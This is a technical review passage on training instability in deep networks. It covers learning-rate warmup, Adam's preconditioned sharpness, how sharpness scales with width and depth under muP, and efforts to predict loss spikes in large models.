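### Warmup and curvature

*A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, by Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), argues that warmup, normalisation and careful initialisation all help in the same way, by letting training avoid or leave regions of high curvature. Kalra and Barkeshli tested this for warmup and found that its main benefit is allowing a higher learning rate. Warmup length made little difference once the peak learning rate was safely below the level at which training fails.

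Adam needs warmup more than gradient descent does because its preconditioned sharpness starts very high. After one step, v contains only the first squared gradient, and some of its entries are close to zero. Kalra and Barkeshli measured initial sharpness values of about 10⁵ in a simplified μP and 10⁶ in standard parameterization. With β₁ = 0.9, these values limit the learning rate to about 0.0004 and 0.00004. Warmup keeps the learning rate low while the preconditioned sharpness falls on its own. Starting v at the full first squared gradient lowers the initial sharpness about 32-fold when β₂ = 0.999, and this consistently improved on standard Adam.

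In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) extended these measurements to models with billions of parameters. Estimating sharpness normally takes many extra backward passes. Because the sharpest direction changes slowly, they start each estimate from the previous step's result and need fewer than five matrix–vector products. Instabilities coincided with surges in preconditioned sharpness, mostly during warmup, when the rising learning rate also lowers the stability limit. Sharpness also increased with depth. To reduce instability, they propose architecture warm-up, which starts training with some blocks switched off and activates them gradually as the learning rate falls. They report fewer instabilities than with existing methods and no loss of speed.

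Warmup can't prevent every later spike, because v may decay or gradients in the early layers may vanish tens of thousands of steps into training, long after warmup has ended. K2-Horizon's long loss excursion, for example, began almost 80,000 steps after its warmup ended. In such cases, lowering the learning rate or making v respond faster is a more direct remedy.

### Sharpness across widths

μP is supposed to make one learning rate suitable at every width, so the sharpness should not depend on width either. Noci and colleagues confirmed this, after rescaling the Hessian to account for μP's learning rates. In convolutional networks, the sharpness followed nearly the same curve at every width, even though the losses and the largest kernel eigenvalues drifted apart. In the neural tangent parameterisation, wider networks sharpened less, and the best learning rate did not transfer. Further tests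 on vision transformers and GPT-2 agreed.

Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because networks at the edge of stability all have a sharpness near 2/η, which does not depend on width. The depth experiments are more informative because, with branches scaled by 1/√L and one layer per block, the sharpness was similar across depths even though it stayed below the edge, and the learning rate transferred. With two layers per block, or in vision transformers, the sharpness differed across depths and the learning rate did not transfer. Agreement across widths also weakened late in training with cross-entropy, as the sharpness began to fall at different times for different widths.

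### Predicting when and at what size

Parameterisation rules predict how the largest safe learning rate changes with network size. But they describe typical updates and cannot be used to predict the step at which a run's loss will spike.

Curvature along the gradient predicts the timing of spikes much better, but using it requires measuring the Hessian during training. The explanation based on v also provides a warning sign, because v should decay at a rate close to β₂ before a spike. Neither gives a formula for how the risk of a spike changes with width. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that sharpness grows with depth, which suggests a link to size, but their theory gives only an upper bound, and real networks may be far below it.

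Molybog and colleagues predict that deeper models should spike more because gradients in their early layers vanish, and that larger batches should cause more spikes because they make successive gradients more alike. The 375B K2-Horizon model fits this prediction, since it used larger batches and needed frequent rollbacks. However, the 7B model needed more rollbacks than the deeper 32B model, which does not fit, though the 32B model also had a lower learning rate.
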